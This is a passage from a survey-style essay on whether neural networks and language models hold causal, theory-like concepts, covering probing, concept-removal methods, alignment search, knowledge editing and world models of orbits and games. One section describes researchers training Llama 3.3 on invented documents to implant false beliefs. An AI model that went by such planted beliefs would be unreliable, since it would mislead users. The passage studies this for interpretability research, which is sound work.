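None of these studies tests how models decide what kind of thing something is. There appears to be no published test of whether language models show the causal status effect, people's tendency to give more weight to features that cause other features, or of how they perform on Rehder's categorisation tasks. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), sorts the field's tasks into kinds such as identifying causes, explaining them, predicting the effects of actions and reasoning about counterfactuals, but categorisation is not among them. Tests of categorisation would provide the most direct evidence on whether networks' concepts have theory structure, and they would be easy to run.

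We can use the collider as a test. Suppose 80 percent of roobans eat fruit and, independently, 80 percent climb resinous trees. Each habit causes sticky feet with probability 0.8, and other causes produce them with probability 0.1 (the leak). On Rehder's account, an animal fits the category better when its combination of features is more probable under the causal graph. The similarity column uses the multiplying rule, with a factor of 0.5 for each feature that differs from a typical rooban's.

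| Animal with ordinary feet | Causal fit | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Eats fruit and climbs resinous trees | 0.64 × 0.036 = 0.023 | 0.5 |
| Eats fruit only | 0.16 × 0.18 = 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Does neither | 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 | 0.125 |

The two columns rank the animals in opposite orders. Each extra habit makes the animal more similar to a typical rooban but makes its ordinary feet harder to explain. If a model explained away correctly and still ranked the animals by similarity, it could reason with a causal graph but would not be using it to decide what belongs to a category.

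This version still tells the model the causal links, as Rehder did with people. To test stored concepts, researchers could use familiar categories without stating any causal links. They would ask a model which features of a raccoon or a disease produce which others, and in a separate conversation ask it to classify cases with unusual combinations of those features. If its causal claims predicted its classifications better than a similarity model with freely chosen weights did, that would be good evidence that the concept it uses has theory structure.

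## Whether the structure exists inside the network and drives its behaviour

A model could classify roobans exactly as a causal theory predicts without containing the theory. Different calculations can give the same answers to any finite set of questions. For example, the similarity model also produced the answer "raccoon" with a heavy weight on ancestry. To find out which calculation a network uses, researchers have to examine its activations and also change them.

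Finding structure in a network's activations doesn't show that it drives the network's behaviour, because a network may hold information that it never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, describes some of this information as left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count objects in pictures. In the last layer, a probe can read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations doesn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions does change the answer, although a probe recovers little about the count from them.

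### A probe that reads well and changes nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for people's birth years in the open model Llama-2-7B. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade. They then fitted linear probes to predict the year from the activation at the end of the name. To test each probe, they took the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction and swapped it into another person's activation. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the first person's.

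| How the direction was chosen | Error in reading the year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Search for the swap with the best effect | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Ordinary regression read the year best, but swapping along its direction did no more than leaving the activation alone, which also gives an error of 13.7. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. When the directions are uncorrelated with one another, each gets the weight

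w = c ÷ (v + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between birth year and the activations along that direction, v is the variance of those activations, n is the number of people, and λ is the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression.

Suppose the birth years have a standard deviation of 1, and one direction has a variance of 1 and a genuine covariance of 0.5 with them. Without a penalty, its weight is the covariance divided by the variance, or 0.5. Another direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and is unrelated to birth year. With 8,000 people, chance alone gives it a covariance of about 0.00011, so its weight is 1.1, about twice that of the useful direction. A penalty of 10,000 reduces the weights to 0.22 for the useful direction and 0.0001 for the other.

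Some of the ordinary probe's accuracy was probably due to chance too, since it had 4,096 weights and the researchers scored it on the same people they had fitted it to. But the same failure occurred in a small network where they used every possible input of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation.

### Four tests for a concept

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) gave an early account of what a network should do beyond giving right answers. They drew their requirements from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts have parts, that the same part recurs in many concepts, and that concepts cause a thinker's behaviour. They turned these requirements into tests on simple images.

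Lovering and Pavlick used five image networks, three of them already trained on other images. Each image in their study shows shapes in one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring). The shapes are rectangles, ovals or polygons, with clean or fuzzy edges. The combinations make 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for example, has clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout. A linear classifier on each network's output predicted the class, and separate probes detected the layout, shape and edge.

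- **Grounding:** if only the ovals change to rectangles, the name should change to match. The networks named about 98 percent of such images correctly.
- **Reuse:** a probe that learned to detect "vertical" in some classes should also detect it in classes it has never seen. Accuracy was around 75 percent when the probe had seen one class for each layout, and higher when it had seen many.
- **Modularity:** removing the layout from an activation should leave the shape and edge readable. It mostly did.
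- **Causality:** after someone removes the layout, the classifier should confuse classes that differ only in layout, and still tell the others apart. All five networks failed this test, and went on telling the layouts apart far better than chance.

The removal method was iterative nullspace projection. A researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, takes its weight vector w, and subtracts from each activation h its component along w:

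h′ = h − (h · w ÷ |w|²) w

The classifier can no longer extract any information from h′, so the researcher trains a new one on h′, removes its direction too, and repeats. Lovering and Pavlick reported results after one round. Further rounds damaged every concept, including the ones they meant to keep.

They gave several possible explanations. A network might represent "oval" and "horizontal" but also represent the whole combination separately, and the classifier might use only the combination. Or the network might use the parts in earlier layers, combining them before the output. A follow-up gave mixed support to the second explanation. The parts became readable in earlier layers than the classes did, and at each layer the error rate for classes was close to what errors about the parts would produce. But in most networks the two sets of errors occurred on different images until the final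 layer. The failure might also come from the removal method rather than the network.

"Causality" has a narrower meaning here than in the dispute over theories. The test measures whether an internal representation causes the network's answer, not whether the network represents causes in the world. A network that classified purely by resemblance could pass, as long as it used its representations of the features it compared. To have theory structure, a network would have to pass the test, and the representations that cause its answers would also have to represent causes in the world.

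### What better removal methods changed

Nullspace projection can mislead. Suppose a network uses two coordinates for shape, averaging (2, 1) for ovals and (−2, −1) for rectangles. A classifier might separate them with the first coordinate alone, so its weight vector is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe that relied on the first coordinate now fails, so the concept appears to be gone, but another classifier can still tell ovals from rectangles using the second coordinate. The network would pass the modularity test and fail the causality test, even if it used shape all along.

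A later method, mean projection, removes the direction from one group's average to the other's. In the example this direction is (2, 1), and removing it leaves both averages at (0, 0). *LEACE* (2023) introduced a related method, also called LEACE, that provably removes everything a linear classifier could use.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared the three methods on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They removed information about parts of speech and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 percent.

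| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without parts of speech | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 765 | 15% | 5% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65% | 94% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71% | 94% |

BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so nullspace projection destroyed nearly everything in them, and removing random directions did even more harm. Those results therefore couldn't show whether BERT uses parts of speech. The two newer methods provide clear evidence that it does. Removing 45 random directions had no effect, but when the 45 directions that carry parts of speech were removed, BERT lost between a quarter and a third of its accuracy.

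Removal experiments can also show that a network does not use information that a probe can read. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced this kind of experiment for language models, found that BERT did not use readable information about where phrases begin and end when it predicted words. The study used nullspace projection, which tends to do too much damage, so the lack of effect is more convincing.

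None of these comparisons used the 18 image classes, so the failure on causality that Lovering and Pavlick reported remains unresolved. It is weak evidence that networks in general don't use the concepts researchers can find in them.

### Robins, penguins and bees

In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman reported that people who learn that all birds have some property are more confident that robins have it than that penguins do, even though they agree that penguins are birds. If people applied the rule that every kind of bird has the properties all birds share, they would be equally confident about both. Sloman concluded that people may only compare how similar robins or penguins are to birds in general, without consulting a stored hierarchy of categories.

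Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested both ideas in four open models and then looked for the mechanism. They used 4,032 category pairs to ask questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" In half of the pairs, the second category belonged to the first. In the other half, it did not belong and was chosen to be either very similar to the first or very unlike it.

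One of the two similarity measures was based on people's choices of the odd one out among three things. On this measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82), so a model that used only similarity should extend a property of birds to bees before extending it to penguins.

| Model | Answers that match category membership | Correlation of "yes" with similarity |
|---|---|---|
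| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 79% | 0.59 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 80% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 79% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 85% | 0.65 |

Both membership and similarity affected the models' answers. On average, the models leaned towards "yes" for members, including dissimilar ones, and towards "no" for non-members, including similar ones. Llama 3 was the exception and, on this measure, leaned towards "yes" for similar non-members. Within each group, greater similarity made "yes" more likely. The models also mostly answered "no" when the two halves of the question named different properties, so they weren't just reacting to related nouns.

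The other measure, based on the contexts in which words appear, gave correlations of only 0.26 to 0.42. So how important similarity seems depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

### Searching for the part that decides

To find what produced these answers, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It checks whether part of a network plays the same role as one variable in a simple causal graph. Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two internal units:

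h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 0.60 for the inputs (0, 1) and 1.88 for (1, 1), so both outputs are correct.

Each of the units h₁ and h₂ mixes both inputs, so h₁ does not store the first input alone. A researcher can test this by running the network on (0, 1) but replacing h₁ with its value from (1, 1). If h₁ stored the first input, this would have the same effect as changing that input to 1, and the answer would become "true". Instead, the sum rises only to 1.54 and the answer stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from (1, 1) and rotating back raises the sum to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

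A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a computer has to find the rotation. For the questions about daxable birds, the search goes like this:

1. The researchers write down a causal graph in which the answer depends on a variable, "B is a kind of A".
2. They pair two questions, such as one about birds and orchids (where the answer should be "no") and one about birds and robins ("yes").
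3. They run the model on both and record its activations at one layer and one word.
4. They rotate the activations, copy some of the new coordinates from the robin question into the orchid question, rotate back, and let the model finish.
5. If the coordinates carry "B is a kind of A", the model should now answer "yes" about orchids. When it doesn't, the computer adjusts the rotation slightly and tries again with other pairs.
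6. Finally, the researchers count how often the swap gives the predicted answer on pairs that the search did not use.

Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many coordinates to swap. The swaps worked best at the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma model. With the similarity measure based on people's choices, they succeeded in 80 to 85 percent of cases. As a control, the researchers ran the search with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". The swaps always succeeded less often with these words, so the search had found something about the task, not just a way to force an answer.

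### What "entangled" means

The researchers then tested the same swaps only on pairs for which membership and similarity conflict, such as penguins and bees. Success fell to 63–67 percent. With the measure based on word contexts, it fell much less, from 86–90 to 81–85 percent. They conclude that category membership and similarity are entangled in the models, meaning that the same coordinates carry both.

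Suppose a model stores a single number, which is 0.6 if an animal belongs to the category, plus 0.4 times its similarity. Penguins then score 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.82) = 0.93 as birds, and bees score 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.37. Copying this number from one question to another copies both membership and similarity, and a researcher can't change a penguin's membership without also disturbing its similarity. If the model kept them in separate coordinates, the researcher could swap one and leave the other alone.

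This favours the mixed position, specifically the view that networks blend the two signals rather than switch between them. But the drop may add little new information. The larger Gemma model's own answers matched category membership 85 percent of the time. If about half the pairs are difficult and the model gets nearly all the easy ones right, it gets only about 70 percent of the difficult ones right. Swaps could hardly do much better than the model's ordinary answers, so a score of 67 percent on difficult pairs is about what we would expect from those answers. The search located the part of the network that produces the blended answers, but it didn't rule out that an earlier layer holds membership and similarity separately.

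Rodriguez and colleagues got stronger evidence by running the search only on pairs for which membership and similarity agree, so that it could succeed by finding either. When they tested the result on pairs where the two conflict, success dropped substantially in every model, so the search had mostly found similarity. A researcher who looks for a category using ordinary examples will therefore tend to find similarity instead.

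Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about what the coordinates contain. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for entailment. But these coordinates held the identities of the two words, and the model computed the relation from them later. The coordinates for "B is a kind of A" could also hold the identities of A and B rather than the relation. In another of their networks, which judged whether pairs of items were the same, the coordinates held the relation itself and could not be split into representations of the individual items.

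The method also depends on limiting how the search can transform the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that searches using flexible non-linear transformations find perfect alignments where rotations find only approximate ones, and argues that an alignment should count only if it holds on new data. Rodriguez and colleagues used rotations and tested them on new pairs, so their result is fairly safe from this problem.

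It is also unclear whether people differ from the models here. Sloman never asked people about non-members such as bees. People might use the family tree to decide whether a property carries over at all and similarity to decide how confident to be, and the models' answers roughly fit that pattern.

A model could store a family tree that places penguins among the birds without storing a causal theory of what makes them grow feathers. To test for theory structure, researchers could apply the same search to two stories that end with the same striped animal, one in which the stripe grew and one in which someone dyed it. They would look for coordinates that encode the stripe's origin and swap their values between the stories. If the swap changed the model's answer to "What is this animal?" but not its description of the animal, a representation of the cause would be driving the classification.

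### Tracing a probed concept to its sources

Another approach works backwards from a concept that a probe detects. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, call their version concept-targeted attribution. They replace part of a network with a close approximation made of many separate features, few of which are active at once. They then trace which features contributed to the probe's score on a given text. Researchers had usually traced the model's prediction of the next word instead, but a model can represent a concept that doesn't show in that prediction. For example, after an abusive message quoted in a harassment report, a model may predict the harmless word "removed".

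Palit and colleagues compared the two kinds of trace by removing features. In the open model Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clear for a truthfulness probe, since removing its features changed the next word in a quarter of cases. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the truthfulness probe's features did not change its score at all, so the trace had not identified what produced the score.

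The paper concludes that a model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output. This conclusion is too strong for toxicity, because the next word of a text often doesn't depend on whether the text is toxic. A better test would be to ask the model whether a message is abusive, then remove the toxicity features and see whether its answer changes.

Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one active on insults about people's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs. An important feature for truthfulness was active on place names, which makes sense because many of the false statements are about geography, such as one that puts France's capital in the wrong place. These features respond to surface cues, so for toxicity at least, the probed concept had similarity structure, although a probe trained on different examples might have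 picked up something else.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a task where the probed concept should affect the answer. They told the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to answer falsely when judging whether statements were true, and studied a probe that detects from the model's activations whether a statement is true. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. So the model uses some of the information this probe detects, but most of the features closest to the probe's direction have little effect on its answers.

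### Changing one belief and checking the rest

If the things a network has learned about a category depend on one another, changing one should change the others. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, made 976 edits that moved something into a new category, such as reclassifying a cobra as a kind of dog, and then tested the edited model with multiple-choice questions about that thing's properties. After the cobra edit, the model should answer that cobras bark.

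After an edit with ROME, a method that makes a small targeted change to a model's weights, Llama-2 named the new category 78 percent of the time but gave the new answer for only 43 percent of the properties that should have changed. Guessing would get roughly 25 percent, and people asked to imagine the same changes got 86 percent.

Powell and colleagues also tried telling the model to imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog, instead of editing the model. That raised the figure only to 47 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore probably came not from the editing method but from how this small model, now several generations old, drew conclusions from categories. Rodriguez and colleagues question the assumption in such tests that properties should follow from category membership alone. A cobra reclassified as a dog still resembles a snake in every other respect, so a model that uses both membership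 and similarity would still attribute some snake-like properties to it.

Training on new text changes more than a single edit does. Sobotka and colleagues taught models an invented family tree through sentences about properties. By grouping similar activations, they could recover the whole tree from a model with a billion parameters. They then trained models on sentences that put the same things into different groups. The models' guesses about new properties came to follow the new groups instead of the old ones, although the models learned the new groups less well than a fresh model would have. The representations and guesses changed together, as one would expect if the representations drive the guesses. But such training adjusts many parts of a network at once, so the experiment can't establish which parts mattered.

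Edits to relations between facts have the same problem as edits to categories. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes a model that still names Rose as Alice's mother after being edited to give Carol as Alice's father. Under the paper's rule, Alice's mother should now be Carol's spouse. The paper's remedy is to derive such consequences with explicit rules and edit them in as well. This makes the answers consistent, but the consistency comes from the rules rather than from a connected set of beliefs inside the network.

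Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closest to editing a cause. They gave Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, 24 false beliefs, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked about consequences without mentioning the belief. For example, they asked the model about safety rules in commercial kitchens and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature.

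Targeted edits to the weights again failed to affect the model's answers to these questions. Training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the false belief as true often did affect them, and the model used the belief when writing code for an oven or estimating costs. A false law of gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model's beliefs can be causally connected, but the model may have learned some of a belief's consequences directly from the documents instead of deriving them. A language model generated the documents from long descriptions of a world in which the belief was true, and those descriptions included some of its consequences. The experiments also showed that varied documents were a main reason for the success. Leaving one consequence out of every document and then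 asking the model about it would test whether the model can derive it.

The beliefs were also less unified than a theory would be. After training on the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong.

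## Whether a network trained to predict can answer new questions about causes

Llama 3.3 got its false law of gravity from documents that stated it. A network that had seen only the positions of planets would have to find a law for itself, and the history of astronomy suggests that it could predict well without one. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately but not explain them. Isaac Newton later found that the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

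F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's laws. We can also use the laws to work out things we can't get from the ellipses alone, such as what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy.

### Good orbits and a nonsensical law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

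The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further on a small new dataset, to output the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, and its answers for the remaining points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law that its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One of them was

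F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all.

As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler method, which answers by looking up the two most similar cases it has seen. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers in all five samples, so the task was possible. But the method is an exemplar model with no theory, and it succeeded because it measured similarity on the features that matter. Recovering Newton's law from a network's answers would therefore not show that the network had learned the law.

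Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I think this is too strong, because symbolic regression returns a formula even for numbers that follow no law. The five formulas may only mean that the network's answers were bad.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might fail on it for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way when its data allow several.

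The probe starts from a postulated theory, which specifies when two inputs are in the same state. In Othello, for example, two games are in the same state if they have reached the same board, even if the players made their moves in a different order. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled examples. They repeat this with many random labellings, starting from the original network each time, and compare the answers on inputs that were not in the examples. Two scores summarise the results:

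R-IB = P(same answer, given that two inputs are in the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer, given that two inputs are in different states)

R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

Suppose a counter starts on the left-hand square of two, and each move is "left", "right" or "stay". The sequences "right, left" and "stay, stay" end on the left square, while "right, stay" and "stay, right" end on the right square. The squares can be labelled in four equally likely ways, two of which give both squares the same label. A network that tracks the counter always gives the same answer for two sequences that end on the same square, so its R-IB is 1. Half the time, it also gives the same answer for two sequences that end on different squares, so its D-IB is 0.5, the correct value here.

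A network that uses only the last move can correctly label sequences ending in "left" or "right", but after "stay" the counter could be on either square. If the network always gives the left square's label after "stay", its answer for "right, stay" will match its answers for both sequences that end on the left, and will match its answer for "stay, right" only half the time.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB |
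|---|---|---|
| Tracks the counter | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uses only the last move | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gives every sequence the same answer | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows show why the probe needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that a perfect network gets 1 on each.

For planets, a state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously, so the researchers used a graded version of the probe. They fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state. The network often produced similar outputs for very different states, and different outputs for nearly identical states.

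### Othello and a row of squares

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks that had learned to predict either legal moves in Othello or legal moves along a row of squares like the one above. The table gives the rescaled scores for a row of five squares and for Othello. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a running summary.

| Network | Squares: R-IB | Squares: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
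|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After training on Othello, both networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. But training didn't make the transformer more likely to treat identical boards alike, and it did make it more likely to treat different boards alike. On the row of squares, the LSTM did much better than the transformer, although both predicted legal moves perfectly.

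The transformer was worse at telling two different Othello boards apart when they allowed exactly the same next moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs that allowed different moves. It had apparently learned to group boards by which moves could come next, which was all its training rewarded.

This result and the evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal model of the board can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A network may use a model of the board to predict moves but rely on something cruder when it learns a new task from a few labelled examples.

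Vafa and colleagues also argue that networks with better scores on the probe do better on new tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces, but their correlations don't support this. They combine the scores into a ratio, R-IB ÷ (1 − D-IB), and report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on three tasks. However, they give only the size of each correlation. When calculated from their published scores, the correlations have the same sizes but are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from one network without earlier training, which had a D-IB of 0.99 because its answers were close to random.

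Learning to predict moves helped with the new tasks. A transformer with that training correctly judged which player had more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without it. The first transformer had learned something about the board that it could use for other purposes, though the probe hardly detected it.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about a seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the sun, and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore starts training with no information about which bins are close together and has to learn this from data.

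Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the network's embeddings to see how well it had learned this. The probe recovered the true coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect map and 0 no map at all. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In a simpler task with waves in one dimension, the flaws in the map followed a regular formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

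Here V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. If the number of bins doubles, an equally good map therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data.

The network predicted positions very accurately, so a poor linear map doesn't show that it lacked information about them. It may have stored them in a form a linear probe can't read, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. But if its representations of nearby places look unrelated, a smooth law that depends on distance should be hard to learn from a few examples.

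Vafa and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy, giving the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding a little random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust to these errors. With the best amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted better than networks that used bins, whatever the amount of data.

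What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. Liu and colleagues probed for the force on the planet and for the quantities that define its ellipse:

| Positions the network can see | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the planet would move in a straight line if nothing pulled on it:

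next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago, with a time step of 0.2. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun, at (0, 0), pulls with an acceleration of 1 at this distance, which moves the planet 0.04 towards it. The planet ends up at (0.980, 0.199), as it should on a circular orbit. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the pull.

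The network with the clearer representation of force made larger prediction errors, so choosing by predictive accuracy would have favored the network that fitted ellipses. Networks that were given more positions made smaller errors, probably because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two.

The difference should matter when someone intervenes. If something knocks the planet off course, the force calculation still works, because two positions recorded after the knock contain the new velocity. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions would mix the old and new orbits until the positions from before the knock had dropped out. Liu and colleagues expect the force model to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test such a case. Ordinary orbits contain no such knocks, so training did not reward handling them, unlike the conditions in Richens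 and Everitt's theorem linking robustness to causal models.

The reply has some gaps. In its simulations, every planet orbits the same sun, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass. In the original data, the star's mass varied by up to a factor of ten, and a network would need at least three positions to measure the star's pull. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes. They did not repeat the inductive bias probe or edit the force to see whether the predictions changed. By the formula above, the components of the force are close to a weighted sum of three positions, so a probe could read them from any network that stores the two positions it has seen and an accurate prediction of the next. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the probe's success in reading it is better evidence.

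Probes for physical quantities also need a comparison with untrained networks. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) studied a network trained on video of a swinging pendulum and found that networks with random weights also gave readouts that correlated strongly with energy. Its stronger evidence is that the trained network's own predictions roughly conserved an energy-like quantity, and that correcting the remaining drift made predictions 50 steps ahead more accurate.

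Design choices other than the bins also matter. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and changed other parts of the design. They fine-tuned each network on a few true forces and measured how well the directions of the forces it predicted agreed with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The plain network scored 0.34. A network that received positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its own activations would change scored 0.54, which is still poor for a force that always points straight at the star. Another design predicted positions more accurately than the network that scored 0.54 but did worse on the direction of forces.

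### Bad routes from a good map

In 2024, Vafa and others trained a transformer on routes through Manhattan. It predicted a legal next turn 99 percent of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was incoherent, and it failed much more often when forced to take detours. They concluded that it was far from having learned the real map. However, failing a test of behaviour doesn't prove that a network lacks the structure the test is meant to detect.

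Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. They could read almost every intersection from its activations. When they edited the activations to put the taxi at a different intersection, the next move changed to suit the new place. The failures came from the part of the network that tracks the taxi's position. Its signal weakened on long, unfamiliar routes, and the network confused one intersection with another. Strengthening the signal removed much of the probability the network had given to illegal moves.

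Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal moves had similar representations, like the grouping of boards in Othello. The taxi network had both this grouping and a detailed map. The grouping made many confusions between intersections harmless, because a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. So we can't conclude from the Othello scores alone that a network has only groups of boards with the same legal moves.

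The orbit network could encode a law of force that fine-tuning failed to elicit. I doubt it, because its spatial map was so poor, but nobody has looked for one by editing the network's activations.

### From small networks to language models

The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model's training text includes Newton's law many times. The orbit network's failure is therefore weak evidence about language models.

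Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't explain what they were. In one example, the outcome is 2.91 (in hundred-thousandths) when the planet is 27.0 units from the sun, and the planet ends up 25.6 units away. Anyone who guesses that the outcome is the force of gravity can calculate the last value as 2.91 × (27.0 ÷ 25.6)², or about 3.2. The models mostly did badly. They had surely learned the law of gravity in training, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

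Language models also learn from a far wider range of tasks, which may lead to more general representations. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities. Networks trained on two or three kinds of question developed more similar internal maps than networks trained on one, even when they had no kinds of question in common. But training on varied questions didn't guarantee that a network could apply new facts to all of them. Park fine-tuned a network trained on seven kinds of question to add 100 invented cities. If it learned the new cities through questions about angles, it could use them in the other kinds of question too, but if it learned them through distances, it could use them only for distances. A network may therefore fail a fine-tuning test because of the task researchers chose.

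Language models can also represent a structure without being able to use it reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed common words on a hidden grid and gave models a long list in which each word was a grid neighbor of the previous one. The activations of four open models came to reflect the grid. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the models had to apply it to a new word. They were right only about 40 percent of the time on the smallest grid, and did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before answering, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

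The gap depends partly on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models solved examples of the same problem before testing them, with the words in different places each time. The examples improved accuracy in all nine models tested. A probe could read the grid from the activations equally well with or without the examples, but removing the grid from the activations harmed the answers more when the model had seen them. So the examples led the models to make more use of a representation of the grid that they had already built.

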